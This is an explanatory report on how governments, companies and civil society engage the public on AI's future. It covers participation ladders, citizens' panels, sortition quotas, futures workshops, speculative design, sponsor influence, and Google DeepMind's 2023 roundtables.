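# Public engagement on the future of AI: workshops, exhibitions and speculative design

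## What public engagement on the future of AI is and where its formats came from

Public engagement is organised activity that informs, consults or deliberates with people outside the body that makes a decision. For the future of artificial intelligence (AI), that body is usually a government, a regulator or a company that builds AI systems. The activity ranges from an online forum open to every resident of California to a panel of sixty Belgians who met over three weekends. It also includes museum exhibitions and meetings where a company asks charities and unions about their concerns. Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023), in *Going public*, give two reasons for the growing interest: participation appeared to work in other fields, such as international development and environmental justice, and AI systems can do well-documented harm, especially to people who are already disadvantaged.

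A few roles recur in public engagement. The organiser commissions or runs the engagement. The decision-holder is the person or body with the power to act on the results, and is often not the organiser. A civil society organisation is a non-profit, union, charity, campaign or community group that is neither government nor business. Its representatives speak for members and have a position to defend, unlike participants picked by lottery.

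Informing people means telling them something without giving them a way to respond. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Stakeholder engagement process*, part of its ethics guidance on AI, describes people at this level as "information subjects rather than active agents". Consulting people means asking for their views, usually on questions the organiser has already fixed. In deliberation, participants learn about the subject, question people who know it and argue with one another before giving their views. Sharing power means giving participants some control over the decision.

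Deliberation concerns how people reach a view, while power-sharing concerns what happens to that view afterwards, so a panel can deliberate for weeks without its conclusions binding anyone. People often confuse the two, perhaps because a well-run deliberation feels important to everyone in the room.

### Arnstein's ladder

The standard reference on power in participation is Arnstein's (1969) American planning article, *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. Arnstein argued that participation is another term for citizen power, and that without a redistribution of power it is an empty ritual. *Building "A Ladder of Citizen Participation"* (Gaber, 2019) traces the article to Arnstein's time in 1967 and 1968 as chief adviser on citizen participation in the Model Cities Program, a US federal anti-poverty scheme.

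Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are "non-participation", in which officials set out to educate or cure the people they have invited. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are "tokenism". People hear and speak, and at the placation rung they may even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. In the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, citizens negotiate with officials, hold most of the seats or run the programme outright.

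Arnstein's cases are more instructive than the diagram. In Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents spent an hour discussing where to put six playgrounds for small children. The city had proposed four for the white district and two for the black one. When black representatives objected, an official gave a technical account of land costs, and the meeting endorsed the plan. Elsewhere, repeated surveys found that poor mothers most wanted playgrounds. Most of them did not know what else they could have asked for, and Arnstein suspected that they would have ranked playgrounds lower if anyone had mentioned free health insurance. This is also a fairly strong objection to opinion polls about AI, where respondents choose among the few options they have heard of.

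She saw some value in consultation. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who shopped at overpriced local stores needed consumer education. Residents explained that the storekeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and meant it to provoke. She conceded that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc, and that the real world might need 150 rungs. She also left out the obstacles to greater participation, which include racism and paternalism among officials and the difficulty of organising a representative group among residents. For the purposes of this report, the ladder is also limited because it doesn't account for the quality of discussion, so an ill-informed but binding vote ranks above careful deliberation that isn't binding.

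### The participation spectrum

Practitioners mostly use a gentler scale from a professional body, the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2). According to IAP2 Australasia's *IAP2 Spectrum Evolution*, the practitioners Marty Rozelle, Lewis Michaelson and Doug Sarno developed the scale, which came out in 1998. Each of its five steps pairs a goal with a promise to the public. The IAP2 (2018) version is paraphrased below.

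| Step | The organiser's goal | The promise to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Give balanced, objective information | We will keep you informed |
| Consult | Get feedback on analysis, options or decisions | We will listen, and report how your input influenced the decision |
| Involve | Work with the public throughout the process | The options will directly reflect your concerns, and we will report how your input influenced the decision |
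| Collaborate | Partner with the public in every aspect of the decision, including the choice of option | We will build your advice into the decision as far as possible |
| Empower | Place the final decision with the public | We will implement what you decide |

Arnstein and IAP2 Australasia's *IAP2 Public Participation Spectrum* disagree about the lower steps. Arnstein considered consultation on its own a sham, while the *Spectrum* treats every level as legitimate, depending on goals, time, resources and how much people care about the decision. On the second view, the usual fault is failing to give people the influence they were promised. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Participatory Data Stewardship* (2021), which applies the five steps to data and the systems built on it, opens with the same complaint, that people resent being told they will shape something and then finding the consultation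 very limited.

AI examples exist for most of the steps, though they get thinner towards the top.

Model cards are an example of informing. In these short documents, a developer describes what a system is for, how it performs and where it fails.

In May 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, opened the state's online programme, Engaged California, to every resident for a consultation on AI. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the themes with the most support: making AI companies answer for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. The text comes from the governor's office, which promises only that the recommendations will "help guide" policy.

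The Belgian panel belongs at the involve step. *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (Davies, 2024) describes how 60 randomly selected citizens spent three weekends in early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the EU Council, learning and deliberating about AI in Europe. They produced nine key messages. Arnstein would probably have put the panel at placation, since its members only gave advice.

Collaboration is harder to illustrate. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) usefully distinguishes it from inclusion, in which people deliberate about options somebody else has defined. In collaboration, they help create the options. vTaiwan's *Recursive Public*, a 2023 project from a Taiwanese online-democracy community, comes close because its participants helped set an agenda for AI governance, though setting an agenda is only the beginning of a decision. In that exercise, 307 of the 389 statements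 drew at least 70% agreement.

The clearest example of empowerment is a proposal in Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) for a citizens' assembly that would set how fast the most capable AI systems advance. The assembly would be representative of humanity and independent of both governments and AI companies.

IAP2 is revising the spectrum. Practitioners who responded to IAP2 Canada's *Designed Spectrum Evolution* (2025) valued its simplicity but disliked its straight line and wanted the words "Consult" and "Empower" reconsidered. IAP2 (2026) ran a survey on new concepts until June 2026, and a working group submitted its recommendations in late July. JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), by a consultant who took part in the discussions, reports that "Inform" would stop being a level of participation because one-way communication gives nobody influence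 over a decision. IAP2 had yet to approve the change when she wrote. The change would matter to museums, because an exhibition about AI counts as public engagement under the broad definition but would count under the revised one only if visitors' responses could influence a decision.

### Five formats and their separate origins

A roundtable is a discussion among invited representatives of organisations, usually leading to a written report. It grew out of ordinary policy-making practice and has no inventor and few rules. The organiser's guest list largely determines what the report can contain.

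A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Members are chosen by sortition, a lottery usually adjusted so that the group matches the population on traits such as age and education. The names for these panels are used inconsistently, as *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) acknowledges, but citizens' assemblies are generally larger than citizens' juries. The Institute for Government, using an OECD database, puts the average cost at about £758,000 for an assembly and £84,000 for a jury, though not every organiser reported costs. A deliberative poll is a related format that surveys a representative sample before and after briefing and discussion.

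Deliberative formats have several origins. In the early 1970s Ned Crosby in Minnesota devised the citizens' jury, and Peter Dienel in West Germany independently devised a similar body, the planning cell. The Danish Board of Technology, which advised Denmark's parliament, added the consensus conference in 1987. It borrowed the idea from American medicine, where panels of specialists met to agree on what the evidence showed about a treatment, but it replaced the specialists with lay people. The lay panel questioned experts in public and then wrote its own report. The first subject was gene technology. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes such assemblies, counts more than 1,000 deliberative processes worldwide.

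In a futures workshop, participants construct and compare possible futures instead of reacting to a finished proposal. Robert Jungk, a writer and anti-nuclear campaigner, developed the method from the 1960s because he thought experts and the powerful had taken over the planning of the future. He and Norbert Müllert set it out in a German handbook in 1981. Participants first criticise the present, then imagine without constraint, and finally work out how much of what they imagined they could put into practice. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) groups the many variants that followed as "participatory futures" and credits them with giving communities a sense of ownership over the future.

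Speculative design means making objects, images or services from an imagined future to provoke discussion of it. Design fiction is the branch that tells a story through an object or text presented as if it already existed, such as a user manual for a product nobody has built. Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby, who taught at the Royal College of Art in London, developed speculative design from the 1990s under the name critical design, using products to question the assumptions behind consumer technology. It developed in design schools and galleries, where nobody expected the audience to be representative of the population or ministers to use the results.

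Exhibitions place objects, text and activities in a space that visitors move through at their own pace. Science museums began as collections of instruments and machines. The Exploratorium, which opened in San Francisco in 1969, helped spread the idea that visitors should handle the exhibits and experiment. In Britain, angry disputes over mad cow disease and genetically modified crops pushed scientific institutions from explaining science towards debating it around 2000. Museums have since also begun to borrow from citizens' panels. *How UK museums are embracing citizens' assemblies to help frame their futures* (Harris, 2026) reports that the National Gallery and the Imperial War Museum are asking the public about the museums' own purpose and priorities.

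Because these formats have different histories, people judge them by different standards. Designers consider a speculative object successful if it starts a furious argument, but a citizens' jury has to do more than that to succeed.

### How the formats met around AI

British institutions began consulting the public about AI well before chatbots were widespread. The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, started a project on machine learning in November 2015. Its events reached over 15,000 people, and it ran a public dialogue with the polling firm Ipsos MORI. The RSA, the innovation charity Nesta and the British Science Association followed with their own projects, but none of the four organisations built much on the others' work.

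Involve, a British public participation charity, held three half-day roundtables on this problem with the AI company DeepMind between September and November 2018. According to Involve, participants mapped perspectives on AI and its effects at the first meeting, examined the four existing projects at the second, and looked for a better way to hold a public debate on AI in public services at the third. The guests were social scientists, AI researchers and business leaders, ethicists, engagement practitioners and people from the arts.

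Involve's *How to Stimulate Effective Public Engagement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that participants could not agree on what public engagement was for, and suggests that the organisers' own framing may have been too broad. One participant praised the range of voices but found that the conversations "struggled to find focus". Involve warned that many bodies might ask the public different questions for different purposes, leaving hard-pressed policymakers unable to make sense of the answers. Participants did agree that engagement was valuable, but this is weak evidence because the organisers had invited them for their interest in it, and no panel of the public took part.

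One suggestion from the meetings combined the separate traditions by matching the method to a technology's stage of development: futures-focused engagement when it is an idea, scenario-based engagement during design, and deliberation once it is ready for use. Participants also wanted people from the arts more closely involved.

Public engagement on AI grew quickly from 2023, after ChatGPT made AI widely known. That year Google DeepMind held roundtables on AI policy, and the People's Panel on AI met in the UK in November. The Innovation in Politics Institute describes the Belgian panel of 2024 as the first consultation on AI launched by an EU institution, and notes that some large technology firms had started their own participation projects. In November 2025 the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* combined a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland with an assembly that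 met for four full days. The parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany, chose AI in public services as the topic of the state's first citizens' assembly, according to *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI*. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies, Field Reid and colleagues (2026) draw on a case book with examples from every continent and urge the United Nations to connect such exercises to its new Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

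It is much less clear whether public influence has grown along with the number of events. Groves and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023, and found piecemeal projects that gave participants no decision-making power. The sample is small, and the interviews predate most of the growth in events. *The Right to AI* (2025) places the people who use AI systems on the informing or consultation rungs of Arnstein's ladder "at best". *The urban right to AI* (2026) likewise finds many participatory projects stuck in the tokenistic middle of the ladder, but the works it cites for this date from 2020 and 2022. These criticisms may well apply to the newer panels too, but the evidence for them comes mostly from older and weaker exercises.

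### Why the future of AI is harder to discuss than a road or a hospital

Organisers who want the public to discuss the AI systems of the 2030s have to use a substitute, such as a scenario, a film or an invented product, because the systems don't exist yet. A council consulting on a bypass can show residents a map. Residents know the junction, engineers have built many similar roads, and the drawing will still be roughly accurate when construction starts. With AI, whoever makes the substitute also chooses which future people react to. If a group is shown a robot carer, for example, its members will give opinions about robot carers. Speculative design and futures workshops can therefore contribute more to a discussion of future AI than to one about a bypass, but they can also mislead people more easily.

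Experts are less help than usual in public engagement on AI, because AI researchers disagree about how capable the systems will become, how soon, and whether the result could be catastrophic. Specialists on a hospital closure may dispute the forecast of patient numbers, but they agree on what a hospital is. Briefing materials (what participants read, watch or hear before they discuss) cannot settle the disagreements about AI, and the choice of speakers already favours some answers over others.

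AI also changes while organisers are planning, and recruitment, preparation and reporting take months at least. In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that AI was developing so fast that it risked leaving governments and human rights protections behind. This was the committee's judgement after hearing evidence, and it gave no measurement. If legislators with permanent staff struggle to keep up, a panel that meets for a few weekends and reports half a year later will sometimes be advising on systems that newer ones have already replaced.

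Participants in the 2018 roundtables sensibly suggested avoiding vagueness by asking about specific applications, such as credit scores or facial recognition, instead of "AI". Involve added that, in its experience, people would rather help solve a particular problem than debate a technology. This advice suits systems already in use but is much harder to follow for future ones, because the easiest applications to name are those that already exist. The examples did not include general-purpose chatbots, which dominated public debate four years later.

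## Deciding what the engagement is for and who takes part

After its roundtables, Involve recommended asking about a specific application, but that doesn't settle how the answers will be used. Before choosing a format, an organiser should be able to name a decision that the engagement could change, who will make it and when. The OECD (2022) tells public bodies to involve citizens only when senior leaders will take their advice into account and the decision is still open.

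When San José, California, tested AI software that spots road hazards, the choice of what the software should look for was a suitable decision for public engagement. According to the GovAI Coalition's *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for US public agencies, the city consulted neighbourhood groups, cyclists and an advisory board of people who have experienced homelessness. After hearing privacy concerns, it dropped encampments and graffiti from the trial and began with potholes and rubbish. The handbook is partly meant to win over reluctant managers, so its cases are probably flattering. Even so, a city can remove items from a detection list much more easily than it can act on general unease about surveillance.

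The handbook allows one to three months for preparation and up to two months afterwards for reporting back and changing the plan. An agency that must decide in October and wants to meet residents in August should therefore start in May, or earlier if it selects participants by lottery.

Often nobody is about to make a decision about AI systems that don't exist yet. An organiser can usually find a related decision that somebody does have to make, such as how to set next year's research budget or what to include in a school curriculum. If there isn't one, the engagement may still be worth running, but the organiser shouldn't promise participants influence in the invitation.

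The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025) advises organisers to say in advance what they cannot change, so that people can decide whether to take part. Involve's *Clear purpose*, a standard for citizens' assemblies, asks decision-makers to commit publicly to considering the recommendations and responding in detail.

Organisers also have motives that they are less likely to advertise. The GovAI Coalition suggests telling managers that early engagement can reduce public resistance and let the agency "shape the narrative". Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* (2025), from a non-profit that AI companies help to fund, lists profit and good publicity among companies' reasons for engagement. These motives needn't spoil an engagement, but an organiser who mainly wants residents to accept a system has already made the decision and should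 call the event an information session.

### Writing the question

It is easy to write a bad question even with a clear decision in mind. *Framing the Remit* (Carson, 2018) collects facilitators' opinions of the questions put to Australian citizens' juries and similar panels. The council in Noosa, Queensland, asked its jury how to manage the local river better, when it really wanted to know whether it should take over the river's management. The jurors got caught up in debating how well the river was already managed. A water company in Victoria did better by telling its panel that it had to balance price against service and asking how to do this fairly.

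Carson recommends putting the trade-off in the question or an accompanying statement, asking one thing at a time, and avoiding yes-or-no questions. The wording should also pass the "barista test", meaning that someone who hears it over a coffee understands what the panel has to do. DemocracyNext's *Choosing and wording the question* (2023) repeats this advice almost word for word, so the two guides count as one piece of evidence, based on facilitators' experience rather than experiments comparing different wordings.

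Suppose a council asks its tenants, "What do you think of AI?" It will hear about deepfakes, job losses and homework, and its housing department will learn very little. If the council has to decide by March whether to put a chatbot on its repairs line, it could ask this instead:

> A chatbot would answer repair calls at once, but it would sometimes be wrong. Under what conditions, if any, should the council use one?

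Tenants can now see the choice and what they stand to gain or lose. The words "if any" let them refuse. South Australia's government used the same words when it asked a jury about storing other countries' nuclear waste. Facilitators disagreed about that question, and some found it too close to a yes-or-no vote, but Carson reports that the chance to say no was very important to participants.

For more advanced AI, suppose a ministry starts with "How should society prepare for superintelligence?" It has to publish rules in June on testing new models, so a more useful question would be:

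> Longer safety tests on new AI models would catch more dangerous faults but delay useful products. How should the ministry balance the two?

The ministry could use the answers when it drafts the rules. But the question is worded as if the models will eventually be released, which leaves little room for anyone who thinks they shouldn't be. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) criticises participatory AI projects in general for this, because organisers invite people to improve a system while treating the system itself as a given. A partial remedy, which Carson suggests for other reasons, is to let participants refine the question at their first meeting, with the decision-holder present.

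An engagement can take its question from a real bill or law. In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that the act covers algorithms that make predictions or decisions about people, and not generative AI. Legislators could compare the answers with specific provisions, but they could learn little from them about public views on chatbots or anything more advanced.

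### Matching the purpose to a format

The OECD's guidelines match the kind of input an organiser wants to a method and a way of recruiting participants. For example, they suggest a deliberative panel chosen by lottery for informed recommendations, and a roundtable by invitation for the range of organisations' views. The table applies the same approach to the formats common in work on the future of AI.

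| Purpose | Formats that suit it | Who should be there | What not to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn people's concerns | Roundtable; small workshops with a community group | People the system affects, and organisations that know them | An estimate of how many people share each concern |
| Obtain recommendations | Citizens' panel; deliberative poll if proposals already exist | A cross-section of the population, chosen by lottery | A quick or cheap answer |
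| Build shared understanding | Series of roundtables; citizens' panel; exhibition for a larger audience | People who disagree or rarely meet | Agreement |
| Widen what people can imagine | Futures workshop; speculative design; exhibition | A mixed group, with artists or designers | A forecast, or proposals ready for a minister |
| Contest an official agenda | Panel, workshop or exhibition run by campaigners | People the official process left out | A promise from the decision-holder to respond |

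The purpose of an engagement also affects what people get to talk about. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, ran a small, informal session with teachers in Kolkata, who tried using ChatGPT to write quiz questions. The researchers expected the teachers to object to Western examples, such as the quick brown fox, but the teachers didn't mind the fox. One teacher worried that if ChatGPT produced similar quizzes across the country, students would learn to predict the questions. The researchers found the teachers through personal contacts, so the session can't be used to judge how common this worry is. It suggests, though, that organisers who want to learn people's concerns should let them use the system and talk freely before asking them for principles.

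### Three ways of finding participants

Anyone can answer an open call, which an organiser advertises through posters, mailing lists or social media. It is cheap and can bring in people and arguments the organiser didn't know about. But the OECD cites research showing that the people who respond are disproportionately older, male, well educated, affluent, white and urban. A larger response doesn't fix this, because later volunteers are likely to resemble the earlier ones. The organiser can therefore claim to have given everyone a chance to speak, but can't claim that the responses represent public opinion.

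In purposive invitation, the organiser picks people for their knowledge or experience. ECNL offers six tests for choosing them, adapted from the Consultation Institute: who is directly affected, who is indirectly affected, who might be affected in particular circumstances, whose help the project needs, who has expertise, and who has relevant experience. ECNL also recommends plotting people by how much a system affects them and how much influence they have over it. Its examples of people who are greatly affected but have little influence include Uber drivers and migrants whom border officials put through automated risk assessments.

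Five drivers can explain in detail how an app allocates their work, which a survey might miss, but they cannot speak for drivers in general. When the people concerned cannot attend, the organiser sometimes invites carers, researchers or a charity instead. These proxies can describe the group's experience, but they have no authority to agree to anything on its behalf.

Sortition usually has two stages. The organiser sends 2,000 to 30,000 invitations to people or addresses picked at random, and holds the adjusted lottery among those who volunteer. The organiser can then say the panel resembles the population on the traits measured. Members don't represent anyone as an elected politician does, since no one voted for them and they have no constituents to answer to.

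Many questions about AI need input from both the people affected and a cross-section of the public. Benefit claimants know best what happens when an algorithm wrongly flags them for fraud, but taxpayers also have an interest in how the state detects fraud. For such cases, the OECD suggests running separate processes in sequence, with the results of one used in the next.

### The arithmetic of small groups

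Suppose a group forms 5% of the population and the organiser fills a panel by simple random draw. Each seat has a 95% chance of going to somebody outside the group, so the chance that a panel of 12 includes nobody from the group is 0.95^12, or about 54%.

| Panel size | Average seats for the group | Chance of no seat | Chance of one seat at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.6 | 54% | 88% |
| 40 | 2 | 13% | 40% |
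| 100 | 5 | 0.6% | 4% |

The last column matters because one person cannot show the range of opinion within a group and may feel pressure to speak for all of it. A panel needs 59 members before the chance that a group gets no seat falls below 5%. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (2025) points out that each extra seat adds cost and logistical work.

These figures also assume that everyone invited accepts. If members of the group are half as likely to accept as other people, they make up 2.6% of the volunteers, and the chance that a panel of 40 includes none of them rises from 13% to about 35%.

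Organisers deal with this by setting a quota for each group, with a minimum and maximum number of seats. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) gives the example of a 100-person panel with exactly 50 women and between 20 and 23 people with a college degree. Reserving at least two of 40 seats for the 5% group cuts the chance of leaving it out from 13% to zero, as long as two of its members volunteer.

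Quotas make selection less fair to individual volunteers. If 320 of 400 volunteers are graduates, in a country where graduates are 40% of adults, a representative panel of 40 would have 16 graduates and 24 non-graduates. Each graduate would then have a 5% chance of a seat, and each non-graduate a 30% chance. According to *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025), equal chances for every volunteer become mathematically impossible once organisers correct for a skewed pool.

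### What quotas cannot repair

A quota controls only what the organiser measures, so a panel can be half women and one-tenth disabled and still include no disabled women. Quotas also don't make volunteers resemble the people who ignored the invitation. For example, a young man without a degree who gives up three weekends to discuss AI may be unusual among young men without degrees.

Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, tested whether demographic quotas also balance a panel's views on its topic. They treated 1,151 British survey respondents as a pool of volunteers and simulated selecting panels on climate change from it. Panels selected with demographic quotas matched the pool's spread of concern about climate change no better than panels selected purely at random. Adding a quota for party support barely helped,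 while a quota for climate concern itself helped a great deal.

Kalayci and colleagues also showed respondents pairs of imaginary panel members and asked which would represent them better. Shared politics mattered most when the profiles included it, followed by shared concern about the climate, and both mattered more than any demographic trait. If the same is true for AI, which it may not be, organisers ought to ask volunteers for their attitude to AI and balance the panel on it. The People's Panel on AI did something similar. Tennison and Davies report in *Let's give people power over AI* that its 11 members were chosen partly for their familiarity with AI, though people who know AI well can still have very different attitudes to it.

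People also drop out. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) found that dropout rates differed between groups across 25 assemblies, so a panel selected to meet its quotas may miss them when it convenes. Some organisers recruit extra people from groups in which they expect dropouts. Very small groups may not get a seat on any single panel. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) shows that a permanent assembly can include them over a series of panels, but this helps little if the first panel makes the decision about AI.

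### Payment, access and people AI has already harmed

People with savings and no small children find it easier to take part in unpaid weekend sessions. The OECD distinguishes paying people's expenses from paying for their time, and recommends providing childcare, accessible buildings and sign-language interpretation. The GovAI Coalition's template invitation offers each participant $100 for a 90-minute session and the partner community organisation $300, so a session with eight residents would cost $1,100 before food and interpreters. Under the coalition's consent form, participants who leave early still get paid, which makes leaving easier. In some countries organisers also need to check whether a fee would reduce a participant's welfare benefits.

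Before its 2024 public meeting on AI, Portland, Oregon, held one introductory session in English and another in Spanish, so that Spanish speakers didn't arrive less prepared. ECNL reports that when Amsterdam consulted residents about bikes that scan public spaces with image recognition, the city's usual channels didn't suit everyone, and some residents preferred WhatsApp or email.

The usual argument for seeking out people AI has already harmed is that they notice faults others miss. The GovAI Coalition cites a US healthcare algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same spending, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. The coalition thinks patients' groups would probably have raised the right questions beforehand. This is a guess and not obviously right, since researchers found the fault by analysing records.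 A stronger reason to seek these people out is that they bear the consequences, and a lottery or open call is unlikely to bring in many of them.

The UK's Public Voices in AI programme, which ran in 2024 and 2025, paid community organisations to lead public engagement. Grants Online's *Funding to Democratise the Development of AI (UK)* (2024) describes grants of up to £50,000 for salaries, participants' fees and events. Applications closed in July 2024 and projects had to finish by the end of the year. That left very little time to build trust, which may be why the fund favoured groups with existing relationships. According to UKAIRS's *How to build the AI-enabled society*, a conference panel outline, four organisations led projects: The People Speak, UNJUST, the Migrants' Rights Network and The Workers' Observatory. The Workers' Observatory looked at how platform workers could be heard in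 a city that runs on data.

*Knowing AI, Knowing U and AIKONIC* describes workshops that The People Speak ran in Tower Hamlets, east London, with vulnerable young people and with older clients of the mental health charity Mind. Each group had six workshops. Participants listed every encounter with technology in a typical day, turned the list into a story, and performed it as shadow theatre, which let shy people act without showing their faces. They wanted more control over how they dealt with AI, a right to reach the human behind the machine, and clear notice of when they were dealing with an AI and who owned it. The organisers filmed the plays and hoped to develop them for advocacy, but they had not yet found a decision-maker to listen to the participants.

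Inviting people from a marginalised group doesn't guarantee a fair account of their views. For the same programme, Susan Oman and a colleague reviewed 320 pieces of evidence on what the public thinks of AI. Oman reports in *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions* that researchers who were positive about AI tended to find that the public was positive too, while critics tended to find that the public was worried. In one case, researchers approached only black women, asked whether they supported AI in breast cancer diagnosis in a way that made this answer likely, and concluded that black women supported it. Oman calls this "inclusion washing". Other studies recruited a diverse sample but never checked whether the groups differed.

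### Four roles for civil society organisations

A civil society organisation can convene an engagement, give evidence to it, take part in it, or criticise it from outside. Many end up with more than one of these roles, and the roles conflict.

Convenors have the most control, because they write the invitation and the question. Carson's checklist rules out any issue on which the organising group already has an approach to promote, which would disqualify most campaigners. The People's Panel on AI shows why the rule exists. Its convenor, Connected by Data, campaigns for the public to have more say over data and AI. Among other tasks, it asked members to imagine how people might take part in future decisions about AI. They recommended putting citizens at the heart of decision-making and keeping the panel going. Tennison and Davies, of Connected by Data, attribute this to the members' experience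 on the panel. They may be right, but the task made the answer more likely. A campaign group that wants to contest an official agenda can convene openly as an advocate. If it wants its panel to count as neutral evidence of public opinion, someone else should set the question and choose the witnesses.

Unions and charities can serve as witnesses, describing cases that officials and engineers have never seen. This works well as long as the witness doesn't also choose the other speakers. Organisations that take part in a roundtable can argue for their members directly. However, taking part takes up staff time, and the organiser may later present their attendance as support, which is one source of complaints about tokenism.

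Critics need the freedom to publish and to campaign. Tennison and Davies note that when the bodies introducing AI won't listen, unions and grassroots groups can collect their own data to challenge official figures, which is hard to do under a confidentiality agreement. ECNL faced this tension in 2023 and 2024, when it tested its framework with the chat platform Discord, whose safety team was building models to detect abuse and harassment. ECNL gathered outside views and worked directly with the engineers, and it says Discord respected its independence. But ECNL was a partner in the project, so its account is unlikely to include evidence to the contrary. An organisation in this position would do well to agree in writing what it may publish, whether its name can appear on results it hasn't approved, and how it can leave.

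### When an AI company pays

A company can shape an engagement without interfering after it begins. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams, including vTaiwan's *Recursive Public*, $100,000 each to design democratic ways of guiding AI behaviour. Moats and Ganguly analysed OpenAI's call for proposals and the teams' reports, and heard from six of the teams by interview or email. By their account, OpenAI did not try to steer the teams after making the awards.

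But OpenAI's call for proposals had already settled much of the projects' design. It favoured online processes that could grow, required at least 500 participants, and described a possible system in which people vote on short statements with coaching from a chatbot. Nearly all the projects were variations on that system, and most produced general principles for a single, general-purpose model. One team said that OpenAI preferred its results as statements of what an AI should or shouldn't do. Few projects started from people's problems with AI, and only one focused on groups that a representative sample tends to neglect, in this case disabled people and people in the global South. Several teams had the impression that OpenAI wasn't very interested in the results. Some of this evidence consists of impressions from a small number of interviews, but the call's requirements are on record.

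Meta has sponsored deliberation on a larger scale. In November 2025 it joined several other companies and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in a forum where 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives two guiding questions: how people should use agents, and where users see the most value in them. The first question leaves room for limits on agents, though the second assumes they are valuable. The agenda was the industry's, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes the topics as questions "the AI industry is considering".

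The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, also took part. Stanford lists it as an adviser, while CIP's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes it as one of the convenors. These descriptions don't make the roles clear enough to tell who wrote the questions. CIP describes the issues more openly than Meta does, asking what leeway and limits agents should have.

Several safeguards limit sponsors' influence, but none is complete. Having many sponsors weakens the influence of any one company, but not of interests they all share, such as selling AI agents. Partnership on AI treats its main corporate funding as general support that donors cannot tie to a programme, according to one of its employees in *Regulating Reality* (2025). This stops a company from buying a particular project, though staff may still worry about next year's donation. Charitable foundations can replace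 company money altogether, but they have their own priorities too. The European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations* announces flexible grants averaging about €129,000 each.

The most useful safeguard is probably an advisory group of people from outside the company who can change the question. ECNL recommends convening a board of insiders and outsiders before the purpose is clear, so that they can help define it. The organiser can also publish the funding agreement and any changes the sponsor asked for, and say at the outset that it will release the results even if participants recommend that the sponsor withdraw its product.

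## Running a roundtable with civil society organisations

A roundtable is usually the quickest format to set up because the organiser can invite people directly instead of holding a lottery. Most of the choices that shape its report come before or after the meeting. Google DeepMind's 2023 series is useful for studying these choices because the company published its own lessons and some of its partners published separate accounts of the same meetings.

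The roundtable series grew out of a 2022 discussion with the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, about how to share the benefits of AI fairly. According to Google DeepMind's *The Changing Landscape of AI*, the company and its partners designed nine roundtables, some in person and some online. Participants came from civil society, universities, governments and business.

| Partner | Kind of organisation | Topic |
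|---|---|---|
| British Science Association | Charity | AI in scientific research |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | University research centre | Risks from the most advanced AI systems |
| Chatham House | Think tank | Fairness in data and its governance |
| Claypool Consulting | Consultancy | Employment for disabled people |
| Gro Intelligence | Agricultural data company | Food security |
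| Institute for Advanced Study | Research institute | AI policy and governance |
| RSA | Charity | Lifelong learning |
| Brookings Institution | Think tank | Global governance |
| Central Saint Martins | Art and design college | Imagined futures with AI |

The last two events were a workshop and an exhibition rather than true roundtables. Google DeepMind contributed to the workshop, at Brookings, where participants heard a paper on international institutions for advanced AI. It also sponsored the exhibition, Model Machines, by design students.

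### Choosing a co-convenor

In *What We Learned*, Google DeepMind says its partners brought a more diverse group and a richer discussion than it could have managed alone, and helped it decide where to focus on huge topics such as data and safety. This is the company's opinion of partners it chose, and it reports no events without them for comparison. The claim is still easy to believe, because an organisation that works with disabled jobseekers knows whom to invite, and people are more likely to accept an invitation from someone they know.

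The company calls its partners civil society and social impact organisations, but two of the seven roundtable hosts were businesses and none was a union. A campaign group was involved in at least one event. RSA's *Future trajectories for AI-enabled personalised learning* (2023) names the American Association of People with Disabilities as the company's partner on the disability report.

Civil society organisations can also convene their own roundtables. In January 2026 the think tank Demos and the National Education Union, Britain's largest teaching union, brought together teachers, researchers and policy experts. They report on the event in *Exploring the emerging impacts of children's use of AI in education*. A union that convenes a roundtable has to find the money and persuade officials to come.

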